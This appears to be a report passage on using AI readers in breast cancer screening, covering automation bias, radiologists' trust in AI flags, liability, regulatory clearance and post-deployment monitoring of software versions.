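Suppose a radiologist and an AI system each miss 20% of cancers, and the service recalls every woman whom either of them flags. If their misses are independent, the pair misses 20% of 20%, or 4%. If they miss the same cancers, or the radiologist always accepts the AI's result, the pair misses 20% and the second reading finds no additional cancers. With the 80 cancers in the earlier worked example, the pair would miss about 3 in the first case and 16 in the second.

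Real results fall in between. Kelly and colleagues found that Google's system missed 45.9% of the cancers diagnosed within 39 months and the first human reader missed 56.3%. If these misses were independent, both would have missed about 26% of the cancers. When Warren and colleagues paired the same system with the first readers at two London centres, both missed 34.6%. The samples differ, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that some cancers are hard for both people and software to detect. The readers can't have been copying the AI, because they had made their decisions years earlier.

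The overlap can be larger when the second reader sees the first opinion. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, with the first reader's marks on the screen. The first reader was an AI system for half the cases and a radiologist for the rest. The second readers found 88% of all cancers, but only 20 of the 52 that the first reader had missed. Independent readers with the same sensitivity would have found about 46.

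### Accepting wrong suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over one's own reading of the evidence. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured it by asking 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS. This is the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a grade that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

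| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group gave the wrong grade more than half the time. A wrong grade doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer, because it may not change whether a woman is recalled. The inexperienced radiologists were also especially prone to follow suggestions that were too high, which leads to false alarms. The right and wrong suggestions came with different mammograms, so part of the gap in accuracy may be due to differences in how hard the images were to grade.

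The laboratory experiment used a simulated AI that was wrong on 30% of the main set. It is unclear which way this high error rate biases the result. Radiologists who see a wrong suggestion every few minutes may become wary. In the earlier worked example, the software misses a cancer about once in 600 mammograms, so a radiologist could use it for days without seeing it fail.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested a real product made by Lunit. Ten readers from the NHS programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read the same 60 mammograms twice, six weeks apart, first unaided and then with the software's marks. On the 14 cancers that the software missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Because the images were the same both times, their difficulty can't explain the drop. But the researchers chose the cases so that the software was wrong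 on 28 of the 60, far more often than it would be in a clinic.

The team also tracked the readers' eye movements. On the cancers that the software missed, readers fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without it. This 6% drop is probably too small to explain the loss of nearly half their sensitivity. Readers may have looked at many of these cancers and decided not to recall the patients, although an average over the whole image could hide a larger change near the cancer.

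Some of this deference is reasonable. If software with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity does not flag a mammogram, the odds of cancer fall to about a fifth of what they were (20% divided by 95%). A shadow that a radiologist gave a 10% chance of being cancer now has a chance of about 2%, and the radiologist may sensibly decide against recall. This calculation assumes that the software and the radiologist judge independently. If the same features confuse both, the absence of a flag is weaker evidence against cancer.

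Even readers who defer to the software sensibly will miss some unmarked cancers that they would have caught without it, so the software has to make up for this by helping them find more of the cancers it marks. Suppose it marks 80% of cancers. If readers' detection rate for the other 20% falls from 71% to 39%, overall sensitivity drops by 6.4 percentage points. Detection of the marked cancers would have to rise by 8 points to compensate.

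In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, and their average AUC was higher with AI than without it. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, they spent more time on the areas that the software had marked and less on the rest of the breast. This is efficient when the software has marked the cancer, but it may make an unmarked cancer easier to miss.

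### Rejecting correct suggestions

Radiologists can also trust the software too little. In ScreenTrustCAD, the Swedish trial with paired reading, a panel of radiologists discussed the flagged examinations and decided whom to recall. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports a 2025 analysis of those decisions. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Flagged by | Recalled | PPV of recall | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
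|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

The panel recalled women flagged only by AI a third as often as women flagged only by one radiologist, yet it found twice as many cancers per 1,000 AI-only flags. A panel that recalls only the most convincing cases will have a high PPV, so the PPV of 22% does not by itself prove that the panel was too cautious. The researchers also point out that the recall rate may have been low because the software responds to signs that a radiologist can barely see, rather than because the panel distrusted it. They planned to count interval cancers to find out how many cancers the panel had dismissed.

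Warren and colleagues already have such follow-up. Their 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases from the two London centres. In the AI arm, they saw the first reader's opinion and the areas Google's system had marked. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages for the 371 cancers that appeared between screens or at the next screen.

| | Flagged by at least one reader | Still recalled after arbitration |
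|---|---|---|
| Two human readers | 51 | 21 |
| One human reader and AI | 124 | 31 |

The pair with AI flagged 73 more of these cancers than the human pair before arbitration, but the difference fell to 10 afterward. Earlier simulations relied on guesses about how arbitrators would respond to the software, and this result is closer to the pessimistic guess.

The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. Xi and Golden (2026), writing for Google in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, say the panels "mistakenly overruled" correct decisions. That description is harsh. The AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 women whose cancer location was known. The arbitrators also overruled the AI on 2,307 women who did not have cancer, and recalling them would have caused false alarms. Only about one in 26 of the overruled women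 had cancer, compared with one in five of the women recalled in the AI arm. Even if the clinic had recalled every overruled woman, it might not have found all the cancers that early.

The arbitrators had some reasons for doubt. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms to compare, as did half of all women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI arm. The software doesn't use earlier images, so it can't detect that a suspicious area has looked the same for years. When the team surveyed the readers afterwards, 15 of the 21 who replied "somewhat trusted" the tool, and 12 thought it flagged calcifications too often.

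Suspicion of AI can also help readers correct its errors. In the study by Sossavi and colleagues, which included researchers from the product's maker, the odds that a second reader would correct a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from AI as when it came from a person. Telling readers that the first opinion came from AI raised the share of readings with a corrected error from 13.6% to 19.1%. But readers also dismissed 13 correct findings of cancer, and the published figures imply that all 13 came from the AI. Final sensitivity was 85.2% when the AI read first and 90.7% when a radiologist did.

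### How many cancers readers expect

Radiologists' decisions also depend on how often they expect to find cancer. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used 758 old mammograms from Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, half of them from women with cancer. Three radiologists, working in pairs, read the mammograms and discussed the flagged ones, first without AI and then with it at least six weeks later. Nobody told them how common cancer was in the set.

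| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening decisions | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone, before any discussion | 69% | 96% |

Without AI, the study radiologists found far more of the cancers than the original readers had, but raised many more false alarms. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues believe that the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was in the study and became more willing to recall patients. They may also have been more willing because a false alarm in a study harms nobody.

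The AI's threshold was suited to ordinary screening, and using it moved the radiologists' balance of sensitivity and specificity back towards the AI's. They changed individual readings from "flag" to "clear" 168 times and from "clear" to "flag" only 6 times. Of the 168 readings changed to "clear", 57 were of women who had cancer. After discussion, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had found without AI and found 16 that they had missed without it.

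In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study, readers cleared more than 20% of the examinations they had flagged for an asymmetry or a distortion, which are subtle signs, and 8% of those they had flagged for calcifications. Most of the changes for subtle signs were correct. The share of examinations in which a reader wrongly cleared a cancer was about 2% for asymmetries, 5% for distortions and 6% for calcifications. These figures do not support the paper's statement that wrong changes were more common when the signs were subtle.

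In a clinic, using AI to sort mammograms into groups can change how likely readers think cancer is. In the earlier worked example, the flagged group has 114 cancers per 1,000 women and the unflagged group has 1.7. People miss a larger share of the things they search for when those things are rarer, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Readers who know which group a mammogram is in may therefore be least likely to find the cancers that the software missed.

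The size of this effect depends on how the service uses the groups. Wolfe, a Harvard professor of ophthalmology and radiology, notes in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that removing half of all mammograms from the readers' list would at most double the cancer rate in the rest, from about 0.4% to 0.8%, a small change compared with the Karolinska experiment. Labels may have a stronger effect. Eisemann and colleagues found that German radiologists spent less time on examinations that the software had labelled "normal". They regard this as a better use of time, which it is when the label is right. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) cites experiments by Kunar and colleagues in which computer marks reduced the low-prevalence effect when they were accurate, but led people to miss more cancers when they were inaccurate.

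### Doctors in training

The results of two 2026 studies of residents (doctors training to be radiologists) seem to conflict. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 residents 15 written case descriptions produced by ChatGPT. Each included an "AI estimated malignancy risk" that was either reasonable or deliberately wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points.

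Residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was reasonable and 45.3% when it was wrong. For cancers, their accuracy fell from 92% (23 of 25) to 48% (12 of 25). Senior residents' accuracy hardly changed (90.7% and 89.3%). They also recognised the wrong estimates, giving them a median confidence rating of 1 out of 5, compared with 3 from the junior residents.

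The senior residents in this study resisted wrong advice much better than the very experienced radiologists did in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. This is probably because the descriptions stated what the images showed, so nobody had to find or interpret a faint shadow. The study is therefore better evidence that juniors are vulnerable to wrong advice than that seniors are immune to it.

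*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026) used real images and a commercial product. Ten residents graded 223 breasts, then graded them again four weeks later with access to the AI's output and their own first answers. They changed 9.7% of their grades. Among breasts that experts considered suspicious, the share that residents also graded as suspicious rose from 72.0% to 82.3%. No group reread the images without AI, so a second look may explain part of the gain. The reference standard was expert opinion instead of biopsy.

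The two results are compatible because Cîrlig and colleagues measured the average effect of a product that is usually right, while the other team tested advice that was deliberately wrong. A hospital's residents could improve on average with the software yet become worse at finding the cancers it misses.

### Designing the check

One safeguard is to have radiologists read each mammogram before they see the AI result. Radiologists in MASAI looked at the images first without the AI's marks and then with them, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026). Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026) calls this order the "cheapest available protection" against anchoring on someone else's answer.

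Pesapane's own experiment gives little support for having radiologists read the mammogram before they see the AI's grade. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the team secretly shifted 30% of the AI's grades by one category, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Radiologists followed the wrong grade in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before deciding and in 33.9% when they saw it afterwards, a difference of four cases out of 180. The benefit of reading first could be even smaller, because some radiologists who saw the grade first might have made the same mistake without it.

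Limiting which decisions the AI may change should protect patients better than setting the order of reading. In Aberdeen, the AI could only add recalls to those of the human readers, so nobody could use it as a reason to dismiss a cancer. De Vries and colleagues found 11 more cancers this way, but the approach required extra reading and recalls.

Services also have to decide what the software displays. Marking a region lets the reader check whether the software has responded to something real, which matters because some marks in the London study were wrongly placed. In Pesapane's experiment, adding heatmaps of the areas that influenced the AI roughly halved the rate at which radiologists followed wrong grades, to 17.8% when they saw the AI first. But the heatmap session always came last, so practice may have helped. Pesapane also warns that heatmaps don't explain why those areas influenced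 the AI, and can make a wrong answer more convincing.

Showing a score tells readers how suspicious the software rated an area. Dratsch recommends something similar in RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, and Warren and colleagues suggest adding confidence values to Google's marks, which currently have none. However, a low score can reassure readers even when the software has marked the area. In an experiment by Taib and colleagues, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the software placed three marks on a normal mammogram, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers would have recalled the woman without AI, and only two with it. The reassurance was correct here, but it would be harmful if a cancer had the same scores.

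Readers also take longer when a mammogram has more marks. They spent a median of 25 seconds on mammograms with no marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more. The Nottingham team that ran the experiment advises vendors to reduce missed cancers without increasing the number of marks. Lowering an existing product's threshold would add marks, so vendors would need a more accurate algorithm.

For disagreements, Warren and colleagues suggest that a service could recall women with very high AI scores without arbitration. This would stop panels from dismissing cancers that the software scored very high, but it would also remove their chance to catch false positives with equally high scores. The English trial EDITH instead sends all such cases to arbitration. A less drastic option than direct recall is to tell arbitrators regularly which of the women they cleared later had cancer, so that they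 learn when to trust the software more.

The remaining choice is whether anyone should read the low-scoring mammograms. In the worked example, the software does not flag 9,440 women, 16 of whom have cancer. A reader who kept a sensitivity of 80% would find about 13 of these cancers, or one per 730 mammograms. If sensitivity fell to 39%, as it did on the cancers that the software missed in Taib's experiment, the reader would find about 6, or one per 1,570. The reader would still catch some cancers, but each would take a great deal of reading time, and a service that counted on finding 13 would be overestimating its safety margin.

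### Loss of skill

Radiologists who use AI every day might gradually get worse at reading without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study of how often doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The rate was 28.4% before AI came into routine use and 22.4% afterwards. Sánchez calls this a signal that needs further testing, because it comes from a single before-and-after comparison.

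Evidence from breast imaging is thinner, because none of the mammography experiments described here tested readers without AI after months of using it. There is reason to expect some loss of skill, since the MASAI arrangement cut readings by 44% and radiologists would get less practice if their number stayed the same. Trainees may be at greater risk than established radiologists, because they could come to rely on the AI's marks before they have learned to search a whole breast. But software that points out overlooked cancers might also teach them to see more. A hospital could track its readers' skill by having them grade a set of past mammograms without AI every year.

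### Who answers for a missed cancer

Clinicians have traditionally been responsible when care falls below an acceptable standard. Writing for five radiology societies in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) state that liability may extend to the developer and the hospital when AI is involved. Sánchez describes accountability as shared by developers, the organisations that install a system and its users. Neither source explains how to divide responsibility in a particular case.

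The London arbitrators rightly overruled the AI about 25 times for every time they overruled it on a woman with cancer. In hindsight, overruling a correct flag looks like negligence, because the hospital has a record of the software's warning. If courts or employers judged arbitrators only by these mistakes, arbitrators would be safest recalling nearly everyone the software flagged, and more women would have false alarms.

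When the software misses a cancer and the radiologist accepts its result, the radiologist has made the final decision. Dratsch argues that people rely less on automation when they feel accountable for their decisions, which is a reason to leave some responsibility with the radiologist. But an error that experienced radiologists often make under the same conditions is partly caused by those conditions. Brady and colleagues warn that automation bias may be worse when radiologists are tired or too few to supervise the software properly, and staff shortages are one of the main reasons for buying it. The hospital chooses the threshold, the display and the workload, so it should be responsible for their effects.

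Responsibility shifts further if nobody reads the low-scoring mammograms, because responsibility for a cancer missed in that group would then have to fall on the service that adopted the rule or the company that supplied the software. Eisemann and colleagues want the risks, benefits and legal implications assessed before AI-supported reading replaces human double reading.

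## Regulatory approval and monitoring after the system goes live

A company needs a regulator's permission to sell an AI reader. The evidence behind that permission usually comes from past images and covers only certain versions and uses of the software, so it doesn't prove that the product will work for a particular buyer, though buyers may assume it does. The hospital has to check whether the product works there, both before launch and for as long as it uses the product.

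### Clearance in the United States

AI readers usually reach the American market through the FDA's 510(k) procedure. The company has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the predicate, which is often an earlier version of the same product. It doesn't have to show that the product helps patients. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI products this way in 2025, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

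In November 2024 the FDA cleared version 2.1 of Transpara, the product used in MASAI, with version 1.7.2 as the predicate. The evidence summarised in FDA (2024) includes a test of the software alone on past examinations from seven EU countries and the United States.

| | Mammography | Tomosynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 5,730 | 4,477 |
| Examinations with cancer | 750 | 600 |
| AUC | 0.960 | 0.955 |
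| Sensitivity at 80% specificity | 95.2% | 95.1% |
| Sensitivity at 97% specificity | 80.8% | 78.4% |

The test's strengths were that the images came from several manufacturers' machines, the company had not used them in development, and a cancer counted as found only if the software marked the right place. But 13% of the examinations showed cancer, and many did not come from screening. The company's comparison of screening and diagnostic tomosynthesis used 824 screening scans and 3,931 diagnostic scans.

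The company found no deviations in any subgroup, but some subgroups were small. Only 37 of the examinations with cancer came from Black women. If the software found 30 of those cancers, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 65% to 92%. Some of the published counts are also inconsistent. The table lists a total of 529 examinations of white non-Hispanic women, but 728 examinations without cancer in the same group.

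The clearance covers Transpara only as an aid to a doctor who reads every examination, not for replacing a reader or leaving low-scoring examinations unread. Other companies support their applications with reader studies, in which radiologists read past cases with and without the software. These studies capture some of how readers interact with the software, but they have the laboratory problems described earlier.

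In October 2025 the AI company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to let manufacturers sell some new radiology products without this review. The exemption would have covered the product category that includes Transpara. The FDA refused in April 2026. Carey reports that Harrison.ai argued in its petition that radiologists readily notice when such software goes wrong. The FDA replied that in screening mammography a doctor often can't tell a true positive from a false one without a biopsy. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the agency also pointed to the limits of monitoring products after launch. The sample sizes calculated below support the FDA on this point.

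### Agreed plans for software changes

A company that significantly changes its software normally needs a new clearance from the FDA. But it can agree with the FDA on a predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes and how the company will test them. The company can then release changes that follow the plan without another application.

MammoScreen 4, made by the French company Therapixel, has such a plan. It covers changes that let the software accept images from more types of X-ray machine (FDA, 2025). This is convenient for hospitals with new equipment, but Schurz and colleagues found that a change of machine can shift scores badly for MammoScreen and two other products.

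The test behind the clearance leaves a similar gap. It used 1,475 patients who had scans on both an older and a newer Hologic machine. MammoScreen 4 had an AUC of 0.894 on the newer machine, and MammoScreen 2 had an AUC of 0.867 on the older one. Because both the software and the machine changed, the comparison can't show whether the newer machine made the task harder and the newer software made up for it.

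### European and British rules

In the European Union, a product needs a CE mark under the medical device rules, which sort devices into four classes by risk. Diagnostic software generally falls above the lowest class, so an independent organisation called a notified body must assess it. Some products can stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class, with certificates issued under earlier rules, so a buyer should ask which rules a product's CE mark is based on. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify the current rules.

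The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, will add duties concerning training and test data, documentation and quality management. Medical devices that contain AI remain in the Act's high-risk category, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, so the duties will apply to these devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

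Notified bodies will check whether devices meet the AI Act's requirements as part of the ordinary device assessment. The Commission also has until August 2027 to specify which of the Act's duties it will limit because device law already protects patients equally well (full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

Two of the amendments affect hospitals directly. One requires them to take measures to improve their staff's understanding of AI. The other allows them, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data such as ethnicity to check a high-risk system for bias, although this helps only if they record ethnicity.

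In the UK, the decision to use a product in the national screening programmes is separate from permission to sell it. The UK National Screening Committee advises ministers on major changes to the programmes. The committee's position, as given on its *Breast cancer* page in August 2026, comes from a 2021 review, which concluded that the committee needed more evidence before recommending AI to classify mammograms. The committee helped to establish the EDITH trial, which should supply some of that evidence. In its *Guidance on evaluating AI for use in breast screening* (2022), the committee warns that the wrong AI systems could increase the harms of screening.

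### What approval leaves to the buyer

In guidance for five radiology societies, Brady and colleagues advise buyers to test a product on their own images before they use it. If that isn't feasible, buyers should at least compare their machines and patients with those in the company's tests. For each likely error, they should ask how often it will happen, whether staff will notice it and be able to correct it, and how much harm it will do if they don't. Missing AI results may be common, but staff can easily spot them and arrange another reading, whereas a missed cancer, though much rarer, may go unnoticed for years.

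The guidance also suggests collecting impressive cases, which it calls "WOW cases", to win radiologists' support. This could encourage automation bias, because radiologists who see mainly the software's best work may trust it too much. The guidance recommends showing them its typical false alarms and missed cancers too, which should reduce the risk.

Many hospitals do not regularly check their AI software. Brady and colleagues cite a survey in which a large majority of respondents did not routinely assess their AI's accuracy. Lip, Novak and colleagues (2024), in *Adoption, orchestration, and deployment of artificial intelligence within the National Health Service*, report that most NHS trusts (the organisations that run hospitals) lack the capability to validate and monitor AI. They propose national test platforms to do this for trusts that can't. They also say that CE-marked products frequently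 lack peer-reviewed evidence that they work.

### Why a new version is a new test

A hospital that has tested one version of a product can't assume that the results apply to the next version. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran Transpara 1.7 and 2.1 on the same 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. These included 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening and 200 interval cancers. The software scores each examination from 1 to 10.

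| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, both kinds of cancer | 0.908 | 0.928 |
| All examinations scored 10 | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| Screen-detected cancers scored 10 | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Interval cancers scored 10 | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| Radiologists' false-positive recalls scored 10 | 25.2% | 31.4% |
| All examinations scored 1 | 12.2% | 9.0% |

The new version performed better overall, but the gain came from cancers that radiologists had found without AI. It gave the top score to almost as many interval cancers as the old version did. It also agreed more often with the radiologists' false alarms, which could make those cases harder for an arbitrator to dismiss.

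The totals don't show how often "substantially equivalent" versions score the same woman's examination differently. After the update, the score rose to 10 for 81 cancers and fell below 10 for 35, together about one cancer in eight. Eleven of the 35 were screen-detected, and in three of those both radiologists had rated the images as at least moderately suspicious. Under the MASAI rule, the update would move all 35 examinations from two readers to one.

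An update can also change how much work the software saves. A service that didn't read examinations with a score of 1 would have skipped 14,347 with the old version and 10,563 with the new one, about a quarter fewer. The skipped examinations would have included 14 cancers with the old version and 2 with the new one.

MASAI used Transpara version 1.7, so the best trial evidence for Transpara is for software the company has since replaced. Larsen and colleagues suggest that version 2.1 might find more cancers than version 1.7 did in MASAI. That is plausible, but all their images came from one model of Siemens mammography machine, and the lack of progress on interval cancers is a reason for caution.

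Before accepting an update, a hospital can run the old and new versions on the same recent cases, look at every cancer whose result changes, and reset the threshold if necessary. The hospital's contract with the company should require it to announce updates in advance and keep the old version available until these checks are complete.

### A monitoring plan

Brady and colleagues recommend re-evaluating every AI product at least once a year. Screening services need some checks much more often, because the machine upgrades in Aberdeen changed the AI's results from one day to the next. The plan below is for a hypothetical service that screens 40,000 women a year, or 800 a week for 50 weeks, on five equally busy machines. The limits in it are examples.

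| When | What staff check | When they act |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | Every examination has an AI result or a recorded reason for not having one | Any examination has neither |
| Weekly | Average score and share of women flagged, for each machine | A figure is more than three standard errors from that machine's usual value |
| Monthly | Recall and arbitration rates | A rate passes a limit set before launch |
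| Weekly and after any update | Scores on stored test cases and a phantom | Stored cases score differently, or phantom scores move beyond their usual range |
| Yearly | Accuracy on recent cases, and each new interval cancer | Errors form a pattern |

The daily check would have caught the computer fault in Aberdeen. At this service, a fault on that scale would mean about 46 women's images a day did not reach the AI. If the software replaces a reader, any examination without an AI result should go automatically to a second human reader.

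For the weekly check, suppose the AI normally flags 13% of women and a machine images 160 women a week. The AI will then flag about 21 women, with a standard error of about 4. The limit, three standard errors above that average, is 33 flags. In Aberdeen, the flag rate rose to at least 24% after the upgrades. That rate would produce at least 38 flags in this example, so staff would probably notice the change in the first week.

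A limit tighter than three standard errors would cause too many false alarms. Checking five machines weekly for 50 weeks gives 250 checks a year. At the usual 5% significance level, about 12 of these would raise an alarm by chance, compared with about one at three standard errors.

Smaller shifts take longer to notice. Detecting a rise from 13% to 15% in the share of women flagged takes about 4,700 women in each period, or seven months on one machine. Monitoring the average score uses information from every woman, not just those near the threshold. If the scores follow a bell curve, this would detect the same shift with about 1,900 women, in three months.

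Brady and colleagues also suggest tracking how often the AI agrees with the radiologist's report. This works only if the radiologist decides before seeing the AI's result. Otherwise, automation bias can keep agreement high even as both the AI and the radiologist get worse.

The service should set limits for recall and arbitration in advance, as Google's team did before its silent run in London. These limits should allow for the share of women attending their first screen.

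### Why counting cancers is too slow

The most obvious way to monitor an AI reader is to count the cancers that the service finds. But cancers are so rare that this gives a warning far too late. To compare two periods, a service needs roughly this number of women in each:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates before and after the change. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change with a two-sided test at the 5% level.

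| Change | Women needed in each period | Time at 40,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls rise from 5% to 6% | 8,150 | 10 weeks |
| Cancers found fall from 8 to 4 per 1,000 | 5,850 | 7 weeks |
| Cancers found fall from 8 to 6 per 1,000 | 27,300 | 8 months |
| Cancers found fall from 8 to 7 per 1,000 | 117,000 | 2.9 years |
| Interval cancers rise from 3 to 3.5 per 1,000 | 203,000 | 5 years, plus follow-up |

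The formula divides by the square of the difference, so a change one-tenth the size would require 100 times as many women, all else equal. Cancers are less common than recalls, which makes the numerator smaller, so the service would need only about 14 times as many. If the detection rate fell from 8 to 7 per 1,000, the service would have missed about 117 cancers by the time it had enough data to detect the fall.

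Recall rates give a faster warning, but they can fail to reveal the most dangerous fault. Software that starts to overlook cancers may still flag the same number of women, but different ones. In the Norwegian comparison, the share of examinations scored 10 changed by 0.6 percentage points, while one cancer in eight moved into or out of that group.

Interval cancers are still worth auditing one by one. A service of this size can expect about 120 for each year of screening. For each cancer, staff can check whether the AI processed the images, what score it gave, whether it marked the right place, and whether an arbitrator dismissed its flag. Ten cancers that the AI marked correctly but arbitrators dismissed would indicate a different problem from ten that the AI scored as low risk.

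Re-reading a random sample of low-scoring examinations is less productive. In the earlier worked example, 1,000 of them would contain only about two cancers.

### Stored cases and phantoms

Brady and colleagues describe another check, which doesn't require waiting for new cancers: keeping a fixed set of past cases, including difficult and borderline ones, and running the AI on it regularly. AI products on the market generally do not learn during use, so the same images should produce the same scores each time. If they don't, someone has changed the software or its settings. The set should include enough cancers that score near the threshold to show what a new version would miss.

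Scanning a physical phantom can reveal a change in the X-ray machine, as de Vries and colleagues suggested after the Aberdeen evaluation. Staff would first scan the phantom repeatedly to learn how much its score normally varies, then scan it every week and after every upgrade. Stored images can't reveal such a change because they were taken before it, and neither can the virtual breasts used in VICTRE, because the clinic's own machine never images them.

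Phantom checks are still only a proposed method for monitoring AI. The phantom must look enough like a breast for the software to accept it, and its score may not shift as much as patients' scores do. An unusual phantom score is therefore a reason to check patients' scores, but staff shouldn't use it to set a new threshold.

### When to pause the system

Brady and colleagues advise hospitals to decide in advance whom to notify when monitoring reveals a fault, and how to work while they investigate it. The rules should be stricter about too few flags than too many. Extra flags create work and may lead to unnecessary recalls, but people can still review them. With too few flags, staff may miss cancers without any warning.

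A service could pause the AI at once if results went to the wrong patients or if flags on any machine fell below the lower weekly limit. If flags rose above the upper limit, the service could continue for a short time if arbitrators could handle the extra cases. When only one machine is affected, only its images need to go back to human double reading. Staff should also re-read the examinations that the faulty system helped to clear, starting from the first abnormal week. Before restarting, they would test the corrected system on recent cases and run it without using its results in patient care.

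A screening service can pause its AI only if it has enough people to read the mammograms without it. Double reading for 800 women a week takes 1,600 readings. If the AI had cut this by 44%, as in the MASAI trial, switching it off would add about 700 readings a week. A service that no longer had the readers for this would have to delay results or keep using software it didn't trust. It therefore needs spare capacity or an agreement with other services.

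### Who holds the data and reports incidents

No single hospital or company has all the information needed for monitoring. The company may know the scores and software versions. The hospital knows which machine took the images, what the readers decided and what the biopsies showed. A woman with an interval cancer may go to a different hospital for diagnosis, so a cancer registry is often the best source for those cases.

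Pooling these data would greatly shorten the wait. The English programme screens about 2.15 million women a year, or 117,000 in about three weeks. If it used five products equally, each would reach that number in about 14 weeks, plus the time needed for diagnosis. Other changes in the programme could still affect the result. Pooled data would also help to show whether a fault was linked to the AI version, the machine model or the hospital.

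The screening programme or a public registry is the best body to hold these records, because it can compare competing products and has no reason to hide a poor result. Norway already has much of what is needed. Larsen and several colleagues at its Cancer Registry could test two AI versions against complete cancer records, and a programme with similar records could do the same before each update reaches patients. Brady and colleagues also favour shared registries, which would help companies find weaknesses, and warn that few hospitals could afford to build continuous monitoring alone.

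Incident reporting has a similar gap. American manufacturers must report device-related adverse events to the FDA. In Britain, guidance from the medicines and devices regulator lists a failure to identify signs of stroke on a brain scan as an example of a reportable incident. But a manufacturer often learns of a missed cancer only if the hospital reports it, and a single miss may not be a malfunction, because software with 80% sensitivity will miss one cancer in five even when it works as intended.

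Hospitals should report faults that affect groups of women, such as missing results, a sudden shift in scores or a cluster of similar missed cancers. Brady and colleagues want every company to name a person to receive these reports. The company and the regulator need to warn other hospitals with the same software and machines, ideally before those hospitals install the same upgrade.
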